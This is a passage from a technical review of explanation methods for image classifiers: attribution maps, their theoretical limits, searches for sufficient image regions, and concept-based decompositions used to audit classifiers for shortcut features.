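It can also be uncertain which of two redundant features is secondary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can rank all features both faithfully and stably when the features are collinear, meaning they vary closely together. The computer-checked proof relies on the fact that equally good models can differ in which feature matters more. An auditor who retrains a classifier might therefore find that the first and second features have swapped places, with no change in accuracy.

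### Features without a place

Some properties belong to the image as a whole. Suppose a classifier adds 4 points to the score because of an even red tint. A complete method would divide those points among all 50,176 pixels, giving each about 0.00008, which is less than 1% of the attribution of a lamp pixel. Each region would receive a share in proportion to its area, with 0.04 points going to the lamp's 500 pixels, so the tint would not make any region stand out, however the map was scaled. Occlusion would have the same problem, because covering one patch leaves the tint everywhere else.

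Blur is even harder to locate on an attribution map, because it depends on the differences between neighbouring pixels. If a network uses sharpness as a clue, the attributions may fall on the edges of objects, and a viewer could conclude that the network recognises the object's shape.

Integrated Gradients can also miss a feature that does have a specific location in the image, if its pixels match the baseline. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels get no credit. For example, if someone had padded the railway images with black bars to make them square, the bars would be blank on the map even if the network used them. Comparing maps made with several baselines would help. Gradient times input has the same problem with pixels whose value is zero.

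A property that has no particular location in the image can sometimes be found by attributing the score to something other than pixels. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) developed a form of Integrated Gradients that follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one. It shows where the network finds its evidence and at what level of detail.

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, go further by rewriting the image as a sum of known patterns:

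$$x = d_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a pattern from a dictionary, such as stripes with a particular width, direction and position, and $\alpha_j$ is the amount of that pattern in the image. The remainder, $d_0$, contains whatever the patterns don't capture, so the network still receives exactly the original image. The team applies an ordinary attribution method to the patterns. With occlusion, for example, a pattern's attribution is how much the output falls when that pattern is subtracted from the image. Because each pattern has a known width and direction, the attributions can be added up by width or direction instead of by location.

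Schnake and colleagues also describe earlier work in which explanations based on frequencies, or levels of fine detail, showed that an image model was sensitive to antialiasing, the smoothing of jagged edges. But the approach depends on having suitable patterns. On handwritten digits, a dictionary of about 10,000 predefined stripe patterns left almost twice as much reconstruction error as one with 800 patterns learned from the data. Anything a dictionary cannot express remains in $d_0$, where the explanation doesn't identify it.

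### How people read the maps

People can overlook a feature because the map draws their attention elsewhere. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar images with the network's answers. Half the participants also saw LRP maps for those 12 images. Everyone listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to.

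The team divided the answers into features on or near the animal that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur or a saddle, and general attributes, such as colour, contrast, lighting and background. General attributes made up 16.1% of the features mentioned by people who saw maps, compared with 45.4% for people who did not.

This is good evidence that maps change what people notice, but weaker evidence that they mislead people. The study didn't measure which features the network used, so the participants who saw maps may have been right to mention general attributes less often. The two groups of attributes also don't match exactly what a map can and can't show, because the team counted background as a general attribute, although a map can highlight objects in the background. This makes the result more worrying for an auditor, since the background is an obvious place for a shortcut.

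The maps helped the predictions a little. People who saw them were right for about 8.5 of the 14 photographs (60.7%), compared with 7.7 (55.1%) for the others. But participants overall expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, when it was correct in only 42.9%. The study covered one network, one attribution method and two kinds of animal, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Fel reports a similar pattern from other user tests, where attribution maps were enough to identify biases in simple cases but of little use in complex ones.

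### What summing by region can recover

Some of these problems come from how the map displays the attributions, not from the attributions themselves. With a complete method, the attributions add up to the whole score, however thinly they are spread. In the lamp example, adding them up by region gives 5.0 for the lamp and 4.0 for the background, which makes the background the second-largest contributor. An auditor with the numbers can therefore recover information that is invisible on the map.

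Sundararajan and colleagues describe a practical version of this idea that groups neighbouring pixels with attributions above a threshold, ranks the groups by total attribution and outlines the highest-ranked ones. The ophthalmologists preferred these outlines to clipped maps by about two to one across 51 images. But the outlines missed features more often, probably because an earlier step removes small, isolated spots.

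When attributions are summed by region, the result depends on how the regions are drawn. If trees divide the background into twenty pieces, each piece may rank low even though the background as a whole ranks second. Positive and negative attributions within a region can cancel, and the sums can't separate overlapping features or isolate a property, such as tint, that is present in every region.

The total for a region is the amount of the score that the method assigns to it. If the region changed, the score might change by a different amount.

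### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves how large this difference can be. It considers a person who sees a feature's attribution and wants to know how the model would respond if the feature changed by up to $\delta$. For example, the person might want to know whether a watermark affects the output at all.

The person has to choose between two possibilities, such as "the output stays the same" and "the output changes". *Specificity* is the probability of choosing the first when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of choosing the second when it is true, both in the worst case. Someone who ignores the attribution and says "changes" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. These always add up to 1 for a random guess. The theorem states that no rule based only on the attribution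 can do better:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.
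- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the person is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either way near the image and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs can do this if they are reasonably large.

Three models with a single feature show why the theorem holds. In each, the feature's baseline is 0 and its current value is 1. The first model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. The second model's output stays at 0 until the feature reaches 0.9, then climbs steeply to 1. A complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases, because the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. But small changes near the current value don't affect the first model's output, while they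 change the second's a lot. The third model's output starts at 1, falls to 0 and then makes the same steep climb. The feature's attribution is now zero, although the output is just as sensitive to it near the current value as in the second model. A blank area on a complete method's map therefore doesn't prove that the network's output is unaffected by what is there.

Summing attributions by region doesn't avoid the theorem, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of features. But the theorem is a worst-case result about all the models that a network could represent, and training may produce networks whose attributions are more informative. The theorem also concerns changes that stop short of the baseline. Ancona and colleagues proved a limit for removing groups of pixels, which is more relevant to the effect of removing a region completely.

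Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on three sets of small images. For each set, they trained ten networks and changed individual pixels in 20 test images by up to 10% of their range. They checked whether the attributions could identify the pixels the output was most sensitive to. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, as the theorem would suggest. But so were the plain gradient and two other methods that the theorem doesn't cover, even though some of these did much better than chance on tabular data. The theorem therefore only partly explains the image results. The image results also concern single pixels, whereas an auditor usually wants to know about an object or a region, and attributions could be more useful at that scale.

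The alternative they propose is to change the feature repeatedly and observe the output. If the output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, and a change larger than $\varepsilon$ counts as significant, then $n$ trials on one feature never produce a false alarm and have a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials detect a sensitive pixel about 92% of the time. For a watermark of ten pixels, the same approach needs roughly 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Testing every combination of pixels in a photograph is therefore impossible, so an auditor has to choose particular regions or properties to test.

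### Causes, affected methods and remedies

| Cause | Methods affected | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is spread over a large area | All six methods, including those with coarse maps | Sum a complete map by region; cover the whole region at once |
| Scaling, clipping or thresholds hide low values | Any method | Report how much of the attribution is visible; compare several clipping levels; use a common scale for maps from one method |
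| The map omits negative evidence or effects on a competing class | Grad-CAM, and any map that shows only positive values or a single class | Show both signs; map the difference between two class scores |
| Several features share the same pixels | All six methods | Make a separate map for each concept |
| Either of two features is enough | Gradient, gradient times input and occlusion; sometimes Grad-CAM; random masking when there are many such features | Use Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT; remove features together |
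| The feature has no particular place | Any map of pixels or regions | Attribute the score to scales or patterns; change the property across the whole image |
| The pixels match the baseline | Integrated Gradients and gradient times input | Compare several baselines |
| The map draws attention away from other features | Any method | Ask separately about background, colour, lighting and contrast |
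| The attribution doesn't determine how the model responds to a change | Integrated Gradients, SHAP and other complete, linear methods | Change the feature and measure the output |

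## Searching an image for other regions that are enough

An attribution map ranks the parts of an image, but it doesn't show whether the classifier could have reached the same answer without the top-ranked parts. One way to test this is to hide most of the image and check whether the answer stays the same. Repeating the test with different parts left visible can reveal regions that are enough for the answer even though they look faint on the map. Each test needs only the classifier's output, but there are too many combinations of parts to test them all, so researchers have to search selectively.

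### Minimal sufficient explanations

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches. They call a set of patches $N$ a minimal sufficient explanation if the classifier, shown only those patches, keeps at least 90% of its original confidence, and no smaller set within $N$ achieves this:

$$f_c(N) \geq 0.9\, f_c(x), \qquad f_c(n) < 0.9\, f_c(x)\ \text{ for every } n \subsetneq N$$

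Here $f_c$ is the probability of the predicted class and $x$ is the full image. The rest of the image is either black or a heavily blurred copy of the original.

Since 49 patches have more than 500 trillion subsets, the team used beam search, which keeps only a few promising candidates at each step. The search starts with the patches that an attribution map ranks highest. For each candidate, it tries adding each of the 15 highest-ranked patches that the candidate lacks and runs the classifier on every result. It then keeps the combinations with the highest confidence and repeats until they pass the 90% threshold. The widest search kept 15 candidates at a time and took about 28 seconds per image, compared with 3 seconds for Grad-CAM.

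Suppose a classifier names a bird with a confidence of 0.90, so a sufficient region must score at least 0.81. The image has six patches, which the map ranks in the order head, wing, breast, feeder, seed and sky. The search keeps two candidates and tries three additions to each (the figures are invented):

| Step | Patches shown | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | head | 0.50 | keep |
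| | wing | 0.35 | keep |
| Add a patch | head, breast | 0.84 | sufficient |
| | wing, feeder | 0.72 | keep |
| | head, wing | 0.70 | drop |
| | head, feeder | 0.55 | drop |
| | wing, breast | 0.45 | drop |
| Add another | wing, feeder, seed | 0.83 | sufficient |
| | wing, feeder, head | 0.78 | drop |
| | wing, feeder, breast | 0.75 | drop |

The search finds two sufficient regions with no patches in common. The second is minimal if no two of its patches are sufficient by themselves. This second region shows that the classifier can identify the bird without its head or breast, partly by using the feeder. An auditor would then want to check how the classifier handles images of the same species away from a feeder.

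The real search can miss secondary features that the map ranks low. A candidate with nine patches can only gain one of the 15 highest-ranked patches it lacks, so a region of ten patches can't include anything that the map ranks below 24th. If the map ranks a useful patch of background in the bottom half, the search will not find it in a small region. Starting from several different maps, or from random patches, would reduce the search's dependence on a single map's ranking.

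### How many sufficient regions an image has

Shitole and colleagues ran the search for VGG, an older convolutional network, on what they describe as the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. About 80% of the images had a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, or a fifth of the image. The 10 patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest were enough for only about 50% of the images, so the patches that rank highest individually are often not the ones that work best together.

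Chowdhury and Dubey (2026), in *MOXIE*, give two more extreme examples from medical images. They tested LIME, which estimates the importance of image segments by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on partly hidden copies. When the classifiers were given only LIME's top five segments, about 5% of the image, confidence fell from 0.99 to almost zero for a skin lesion and from 1.00 to zero for a blood cell. Five segments may have been too few. Their own method returns regions of various sizes, from small ones that lose confidence to larger ones that preserve it. They also found that the way an image is divided affects the results. Methods that produce segments of very unequal size appeared to give the most compact explanations only because the researchers counted segments instead of measuring area.

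The number of separate explanations per image is less certain. Shitole and colleagues report about two per image when the regions are not allowed to overlap, but their tables are inconsistent. For the widest search, one table gives an average of 1.87 and a most common value of 2. In another, 79% of images have one explanation, 15% have two, 2% have three and 1% have four, which implies an average of about 1.2 and a most common value of 1.

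*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later paper from the same research group, reports that about 30% of images have more than one explanation if two regions may share a patch. This fits the 31% given in the second table for that condition. The later paper also reports that the search covered 5,000 images, not 50,000.

In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) ran the same search for a ResNet-50 on 3,923 ImageNet images and found more than one non-overlapping region in 30% of them. Their own method, which isn't tied to a grid, found more than one in 48%. It first estimates how much each pixel matters by hiding random blocks and subdividing them. It then moves a circular window around the image, enlarging it where necessary, until the visible pixels are enough, and removes any that aren't needed.

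Chockler and colleagues also object to the 90% rule because it doesn't require the class to remain the classifier's top answer. If the original confidence is 30%, a region passes at 27%, even if another class scores higher. When they required only that the class remain the top answer, their method found several sufficient regions in 92% of images. The same network can therefore appear to have one sufficient region or several, depending on the threshold and the search.

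### Structured attention graphs

Shitole and colleagues arrange the results in a structured attention graph because a list of regions doesn't show what each patch adds. The top level has up to three sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each region branches into versions with one patch removed, then two, and so on, and the graph shows the classifier's confidence for each version. A branch stops when confidence falls below 40%.

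One graph shows why VGG labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". A fence on the shore looked like the side of a cart and gave a confidence of 52% by itself. Adding the fence's reflection raised this to more than 83%. The reflection is secondary evidence. It wasn't enough on its own, so a search for sufficient regions would never list it separately. Its effect is visible only in the graph's comparison of the fence with and without it.

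The team tested the graphs on 60 engineering students, divided into three groups. Each student saw ten photographs, with two partly hidden versions of each, and predicted which version the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. Students given the graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, where guessing would average 5. Those given Grad-CAM maps averaged 5.3, and those given maps from I-GOS, a method that optimises a mask, averaged 5.4.

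This is strong evidence that the graphs help people predict the effect of hiding patches, which is the information the graphs display. The later paper adds that the study used images with multiple explanations, where a single map is at the greatest disadvantage. The study did not test whether people could find shortcuts.

The graphs were also harder to use. Students using them spent about 70% more time on the questions than students using ordinary maps. They could click on an answer to highlight related parts of the graph, and students using an earlier version without this kind of help were only 66% accurate. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores fell significantly when the team removed either the highlighting or everything below the top row.

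### Overinterpretation

Some sufficient regions contain little or none of the object. In one photograph that a ResNet-50 classified as "tennis racket", Chockler and colleagues found three sufficient regions. Two included part of the racket and gave a confidence of about 0.23. The third showed part of the player's shorts and gave 0.25.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a more serious case, in which a network trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays sometimes relied on a printed character in the corner of the image. Grad-CAM's coarse map highlighted only the chest area, but a sharper map revealed the character. When the researchers blurred the chest and left the character visible, the network still diagnosed COVID-19, and this sufficiency test confirmed the suspicion raised by the sharper map. Networks generalised significantly better after the researchers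 removed such characters from the data, which supports the view that the character was a shortcut.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for such cases more systematically in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They say a classifier overinterprets when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions with no features that are meaningful to people. Their search starts with the full image and repeatedly hides the pixels whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence least. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, an average of 9% of the pixels was enough for 90% confidence. In an image of a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the plate and table. In an image of a panda they included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light they were in the sky.

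On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the networks stayed accurate when given only 5% of the pixels. Four people who tried to classify such images were right 19.2% of the time.

To check whether these pixels carried real information, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the 5% subsets alone. A ResNet-18 reached 95.0% accuracy on similarly reduced test images, almost the same as with full images. With random pixels, it reached 51.3%. The team concludes that the subsets contain genuine statistical patterns in the dataset. However, the experiment can't rule out that the positions of the visible pixels, rather than their colours, gave away the class, because the original network had chosen those pixels to support its own prediction.

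The subsets were also specific to the network that produced them. One ResNet-18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained on the same data, had 25.8% accuracy on them. An auditor therefore can't assume that a region found for one network is enough for another, even if the second is the same model retrained.

In 1,000 ImageNet images, the sufficient pixels were concentrated near the borders, similar to the border concept in the railway classifier. The search method may partly explain this. Carter and colleagues used a faster, gradient-based search for ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 that search favoured the edges while the slower one gave a different pattern. Each region was sufficient, but a different search might have found others nearer the object.

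A strange region in one photograph may be an isolated case, so an auditor also needs to know whether the same kind of region recurs across a class. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, label the patches in each sufficient region with parts such as "head", "wing" or "background". They look for a short list of part combinations that covers as many images of the class as possible. In one version, which describes how the parts are arranged, they left out the background because they did not consider it informative, so the combinations covered fewer images. An auditor looking for shortcuts should keep the background, since it may be the most informative label.

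### Erasing a region and looking again

Another approach is to erase the region that a map highlights and see what the classifier uses instead. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017) developed this in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing* to outline whole objects using only image labels. They trained a classifier, erased the top 20% of its heat map from each training image, and filled the gap with the dataset's average colour. They then retrained the classifier on the altered images and repeated the process until the classifier could no longer learn the task. For a dog, the first round found the head and the second found the body.

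This shows that the body contains enough information to recognise a dog, but not that the first classifier used it, because retraining forces the network to learn from whatever evidence is left. *Find it if You Can* (2020) likewise describes sending the erased images to another classification network. For an audit, the classifier has to stay fixed. If it remains confident after the dog's head is erased, something else in the image is enough, and a new map may show where to look.

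Even with a fixed classifier, erasing the region that an attribution map highlights can cause two problems. A hole shaped like a dog's head still shows the head's outline, and erasing a large area at once may remove the main and secondary features together. Erasing smaller rectangles would reduce both problems but require more rounds.

### Newer architectures

Most of these results come from convolutional networks. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and let information pass between all of them. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) applied the 7 × 7 beam search to both types, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a blurred background. Sufficient regions averaged 7.5 to 8.8 of the grid's 49 patches for ordinary transformers, compared with about 6 for recent convolutional networks and just over 7 for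 older ones.

Jiang and colleagues found the larger difference when they removed patches from these regions. For Swin-T, a transformer, an average of 7,268 smaller combinations per image kept at least half of the original confidence, compared with 297 for a standard ResNet-50. They call networks like Swin-T compositional because these networks build up confidence from many parts and lose it gradually. They call a network disjunctive if any of several small combinations of parts is enough. The averages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, since a region of 15 patches has more than 32,000 subsets and a few images with regions that large can dominate the count.

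ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, was also compositional. Replacing its layer normalisation with batch normalisation, another way of rescaling activations during training, cut the number of smaller combinations by nearly 80%, and the same change had a similar effect on Swin. Attention, which passes information between patches, was therefore not the main cause of this compositional behaviour. A short list of sufficient regions is a poor summary of a compositional network, because many patches each add a little and few are indispensable.

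Different networks may also need different parts of the same image. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) optimised a mask to show as little of the image as possible while preserving the class probability. Masks for a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt shared 13% of their combined area, while masks from repeated runs on the same network shared about 60%.

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 models and found that the smallest sufficient regions covered about 5–8% of the image for ConvNeXt and for EVA, a family of very large transformers. Other vision transformers needed 10–16%, and the Inception networks 23–25%. The regions were larger when the classifier was wrong. Carter and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, although they required a fixed confidence, not just the same top answer.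 The size of a region is therefore not a reliable sign of an error.

### What a sufficient region can miss

Like the deletion and insertion tests, all these searches rely on images unlike the classifier's training images. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this for virtually every image their method creates, and suggest that region size partly measures how well a model can classify such images. A small region might therefore mean that a network can classify images with large areas of uniform colour, not that it normally ignores the rest of the picture.

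Whether a region is enough also depends on what fills the hidden area. Shitole and colleagues used black for their main results, but small regions were enough for more images when they used blur. They suspect that black patches create false edges that lower the classifier's confidence. Blur can instead leave useful information behind, so *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* recommends checking that the fully blurred image scores close to zero. Trędowicz and colleagues fill the hidden area with a mixture of blurred and distorted copies, and warn that their regions are sufficient only together with that filling. An auditor can have more confidence in a region that remains sufficient with several fillings.

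A region can also be enough by itself but contribute little when the rest of the image is visible, for example because it is redundant with the main object. The tennis player's shorts may have had almost no influence on the original answer. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) therefore distinguishes pixels that are only sufficient from those that are both sufficient and necessary. It also examines how the model classifies the image when the sufficient and necessary pixels are hidden.

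Conversely, a feature can contribute a lot and still fall outside every sufficient region, because confidence levels off near 100%. In the earlier lamp example, scores of 10 and 3, a margin of 7 points, gave a confidence of 99.9%. A region needs only 89.9% to pass the 90% rule, which takes a margin of about 2.2 points, so it could leave out evidence worth 4.8 points. Requiring a region to keep most of the margin, not just most of the confidence, would make such omissions less likely.

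Like occlusion, these methods can't separate concepts that occupy the same place, such as a lamp's colour and shape, even with a finer grid. They also can't isolate a tint that covers the whole image, and the tint remains even in a blurred background.

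## Splitting a class score into concept contributions

Even when a lamp's colour and shape share the same pixels, they may correspond to different directions in a layer's activations. Concept methods look for such directions. They collect the activations that many images produce in one layer, learn a dictionary of concepts from them, express each image as amounts of those concepts, and estimate how much each concept raises or lowers the class score.

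*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main methods for splitting a class score into concept contributions follow the same procedure. The methods differ in how they learn the dictionary of concepts and how they score the concepts, and both choices affect which concepts look secondary.

### Learning the dictionary

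In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) introduced the method that Fel later applied to the railway signals. To explain a class, they start with all the images the network assigns to it, including the misclassified ones, because leaving those out could hide biases. They cut the images into crops, enlarge each crop to the network's input size and record the activations in the chosen layer. In a convolutional network, they average each feature map over the crop, so grass at the top of a picture counts as the same concept as grass at the bottom.

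The activations form a table $A$ with one row per crop and one column per unit. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \geq 0,\; W \geq 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. An algorithm adjusts both matrices to make the squared difference between $A$ and $UW^\top$ as small as it can. For a new image, it keeps $W$ fixed and looks for the non-negative concept amounts that best reproduce the image's activations.

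Since no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to each other, which makes the method more likely to find parts, such as a wheel or an ear. Among older methods, k-means clustering gives each crop a single concept, so it can't describe a crop that contains both a lamp and its housing. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for directions in which the activations vary, so, as Fel and colleagues point out, it may overlook a dog's head in the class "dog" if every image contains one. This would be a serious weakness in an audit, because PCA could also miss a watermark that appears on every photograph of a class.

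For ImageNet's "chain saw" class, CRAFT found six concepts. Two looked like parts of the saw, the engine and the blade, and the others looked like a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. In another example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts resembled dirt and ski pants, which are common in photographs of people shovelling. An ordinary attribution map of the photograph did not reveal these concepts' influence.

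### The exact split at the penultimate layer

A concept can help reproduce the activations without affecting the classification. For example, grass may be prominent in a photograph of a St Bernard but have little to do with how the network recognises the breed. The scoring step is meant to distinguish such concepts from those that do affect the classification.

At the penultimate layer this only takes arithmetic, because the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. Let $v_j$ be the direction of concept $j$, $u_j$ its activation in the image, and $r$ the remainder that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The image's activations are then $h = \sum_j u_j v_j + r$, and with $w^c$ as the weights for class $c$, the score is

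$$S_c = \sum_j u_j\,(w^c \cdot v_j) + w^c \cdot r + b_c$$

The term in brackets is the concept's weight for the class. Multiplying it by the concept's activation gives the concept contribution. For a red railway signal, the calculation might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Concept | Activation | Weight for "red" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lamp | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Dark housing | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
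| White light | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 7.5 |

If the remainder and the constant are zero, the class score is 7.5. The housing, a secondary concept, contributes 40% of it. An attribution map may spread the housing's evidence over many faint pixels, but the split gives it as a single number that is easy to compare with the lamp's.

Setting a concept's activation to zero changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution, whatever the other activations are. Fel and colleagues used this to prove that ranking concepts by contribution gives the best possible results in deletion and insertion tests that remove or add concepts instead of pixels. At this layer, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and random masking all produce such a ranking, even though their pixel maps can differ. The plain gradient may rank concepts differently because it equals the concept's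 weight and doesn't depend on its activation.

The proof takes the dictionary as given, so it doesn't guarantee that the concepts are meaningful or that the remainder is small. In tests on ten ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error (zero is perfect) was 0.57 for matrix factorisation, 0.54 for PCA and 0.66 for K-means. A large remainder is harmless if it doesn't affect the class score, but it could also contain a secondary concept. An auditor can calculate the remainder's contribution to the score, $w^c \cdot r$, and list it as another row in the table.

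### The Sobol index

In earlier layers a concept has no fixed weight, because the rest of the network is non-linear. CRAFT instead measures importance with the total Sobol index, which it takes from sensitivity analysis. The method multiplies each concept's activation by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the layer's activations and runs the rest of the network on them. After many repetitions, it estimates how much the output would still vary, on average, if every concept except one stopped varying. The index is this amount divided by the output's total variance:

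$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the output, $M_i$ is the random multiplier for concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ contains the multipliers for all other concepts. The index includes interactions. If a concept matters only in combination with another, both receive credit for the combination, so the indices can add up to more than 1.

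Fel and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on TCAV, an older gradient-based measure, using more than 100,000 images. Removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in TCAV's order, and adding them in the Sobol order raised it faster.

However, the index can make a secondary concept look less important than it is. At the penultimate layer, where the score is a sum of contributions $c_j$, the formula for a single image reduces to

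$$S_i^T = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

In the railway example, this gives 0.73 for the lamp, 0.26 for the housing and 0.01 for the white light. The housing contributes 40% of the score but accounts for only 26% of the variance, because squaring widens the gap between large and small contributions. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowered the score by 5 would get the same index as one that raised it by 5.

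### How the ranking depends on the dictionary

If the dictionary in the railway example split the red lamp into its bright centre and its glow, each contributing 2.5, the housing would move into first place with the same contribution as before, 3.0. Its Sobol index would rise from 0.26 to 0.41, although only the dictionary had changed.

Dictionaries also vary in practice. The factorisation generally has more than one solution, and the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, which small changes can't improve. The result also depends on the images used. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from separate subsets of 1,000 images, matched the most similar concepts across subsets and measured how much they differed. For the ResNet-50, the difference was 0.08 for K-means, 0.14 for matrix factorisation and 0.38 for PCA.

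An auditor can reduce this dependence by adding up the contributions of concepts that describe the same thing. The centre and the glow together still contribute 5.0, so splitting the lamp into two concepts does not change how much of the score comes from the lamp and how much from everything else. Repeating the analysis with several dictionaries would show whether concepts outside the lamp consistently contribute a large part of the score. This is a better test for hidden evidence than checking whether a particular concept always ranks second.

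### Choosing the layer, the size and the classes

The penultimate layer allows an exact calculation of concept contributions, and Fel and colleagues found that both the reconstruction and the importance estimates tended to improve towards the end of a ResNet-50. But late layers merge patterns that belong to the same class, so a concept there can be hard to interpret. CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and decomposes their activations again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. In a test, 73 people chose whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or with one of its sub-concepts. They chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. Splitting makes concepts more coherent, but it changes the ranking if the sub-concepts replace the original.

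Kumar and Ahuja note in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) that researchers usually choose the number of concepts in a dictionary arbitrarily, with 25 in CRAFT and 10 in ICE, a related method. A dictionary that is too small might merge the lamp with the housing, while one that is too large might divide the housing into a dozen pieces that each look negligible.

CRAFT and ICE learn a separate dictionary for each class, but an auditor can still apply another class's weights to the same image. If the weights for "yellow" were 0.5 for the red lamp, 2.0 for the housing and −1.0 for the white light, the contributions would be 1.0, 3.0 and −0.5, for a total of 3.5. The margin between red and yellow would be 4.0, all from the lamp and none from the housing.

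A dictionary learned only from red signals may lack concepts that matter for yellow ones. It also can't show whether the network uses the same housing concept for both. A shared dictionary can show this, so it is more useful for explaining why the network confuses two classes.

### Ranking concepts across images

A concept can rank second in one image and first in the next, so a ranking for a whole class depends on how the images are combined. Fel and colleagues measure a concept's prevalence, which is how often it ranks first, and its reliability, which is the network's accuracy on the images where it ranks first. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel ranked first in 90% of images. The network's accuracy was only 40% on images where a pile of round, yellow objects ranked first. The per-image rankings also helped explain errors, such as a cathedral roof that the network classified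 as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

However, prevalence ignores a concept that always comes second. The following table gives invented contributions to the class score for four images:

| Concept | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average | Average absolute value | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Housing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
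| Image border | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sky | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The housing supplies at least 30% of the score in every image, yet its prevalence is zero and its reliability is undefined. The border has the lower average but dominates the fourth image. The sky's positive and negative effects cancel out in the signed average. Fel and colleagues' study of feature complexity avoids this cancellation by averaging absolute values, but the result doesn't show whether a concept usually supports the class or counts against it.

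Because no single column shows everything an auditor needs, a more informative summary would give each concept's average contribution across all images, the share of images in which it occurs, and its average contribution in those images alone. To find secondary concepts, an auditor could also count the images in which each concept contributes more than, say, 20% of the score, whatever its rank.

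### A separate map for each concept

A list of contributions shows how much each concept matters but not where it is in the image. Concept relevance propagation, the method that Achtibat and colleagues used on the woodpecker photograph, provides both. At each layer, it divides the score in proportion to what each unit contributed, and a unit's share is called its relevance, $R$. If $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the total that unit $j$ received, then unit $i$ gets back

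$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

For example, if unit $j$ has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. To make one concept's map, the method passes only that concept's relevance back to the pixels, so effects that cancel on the ordinary map remain visible.

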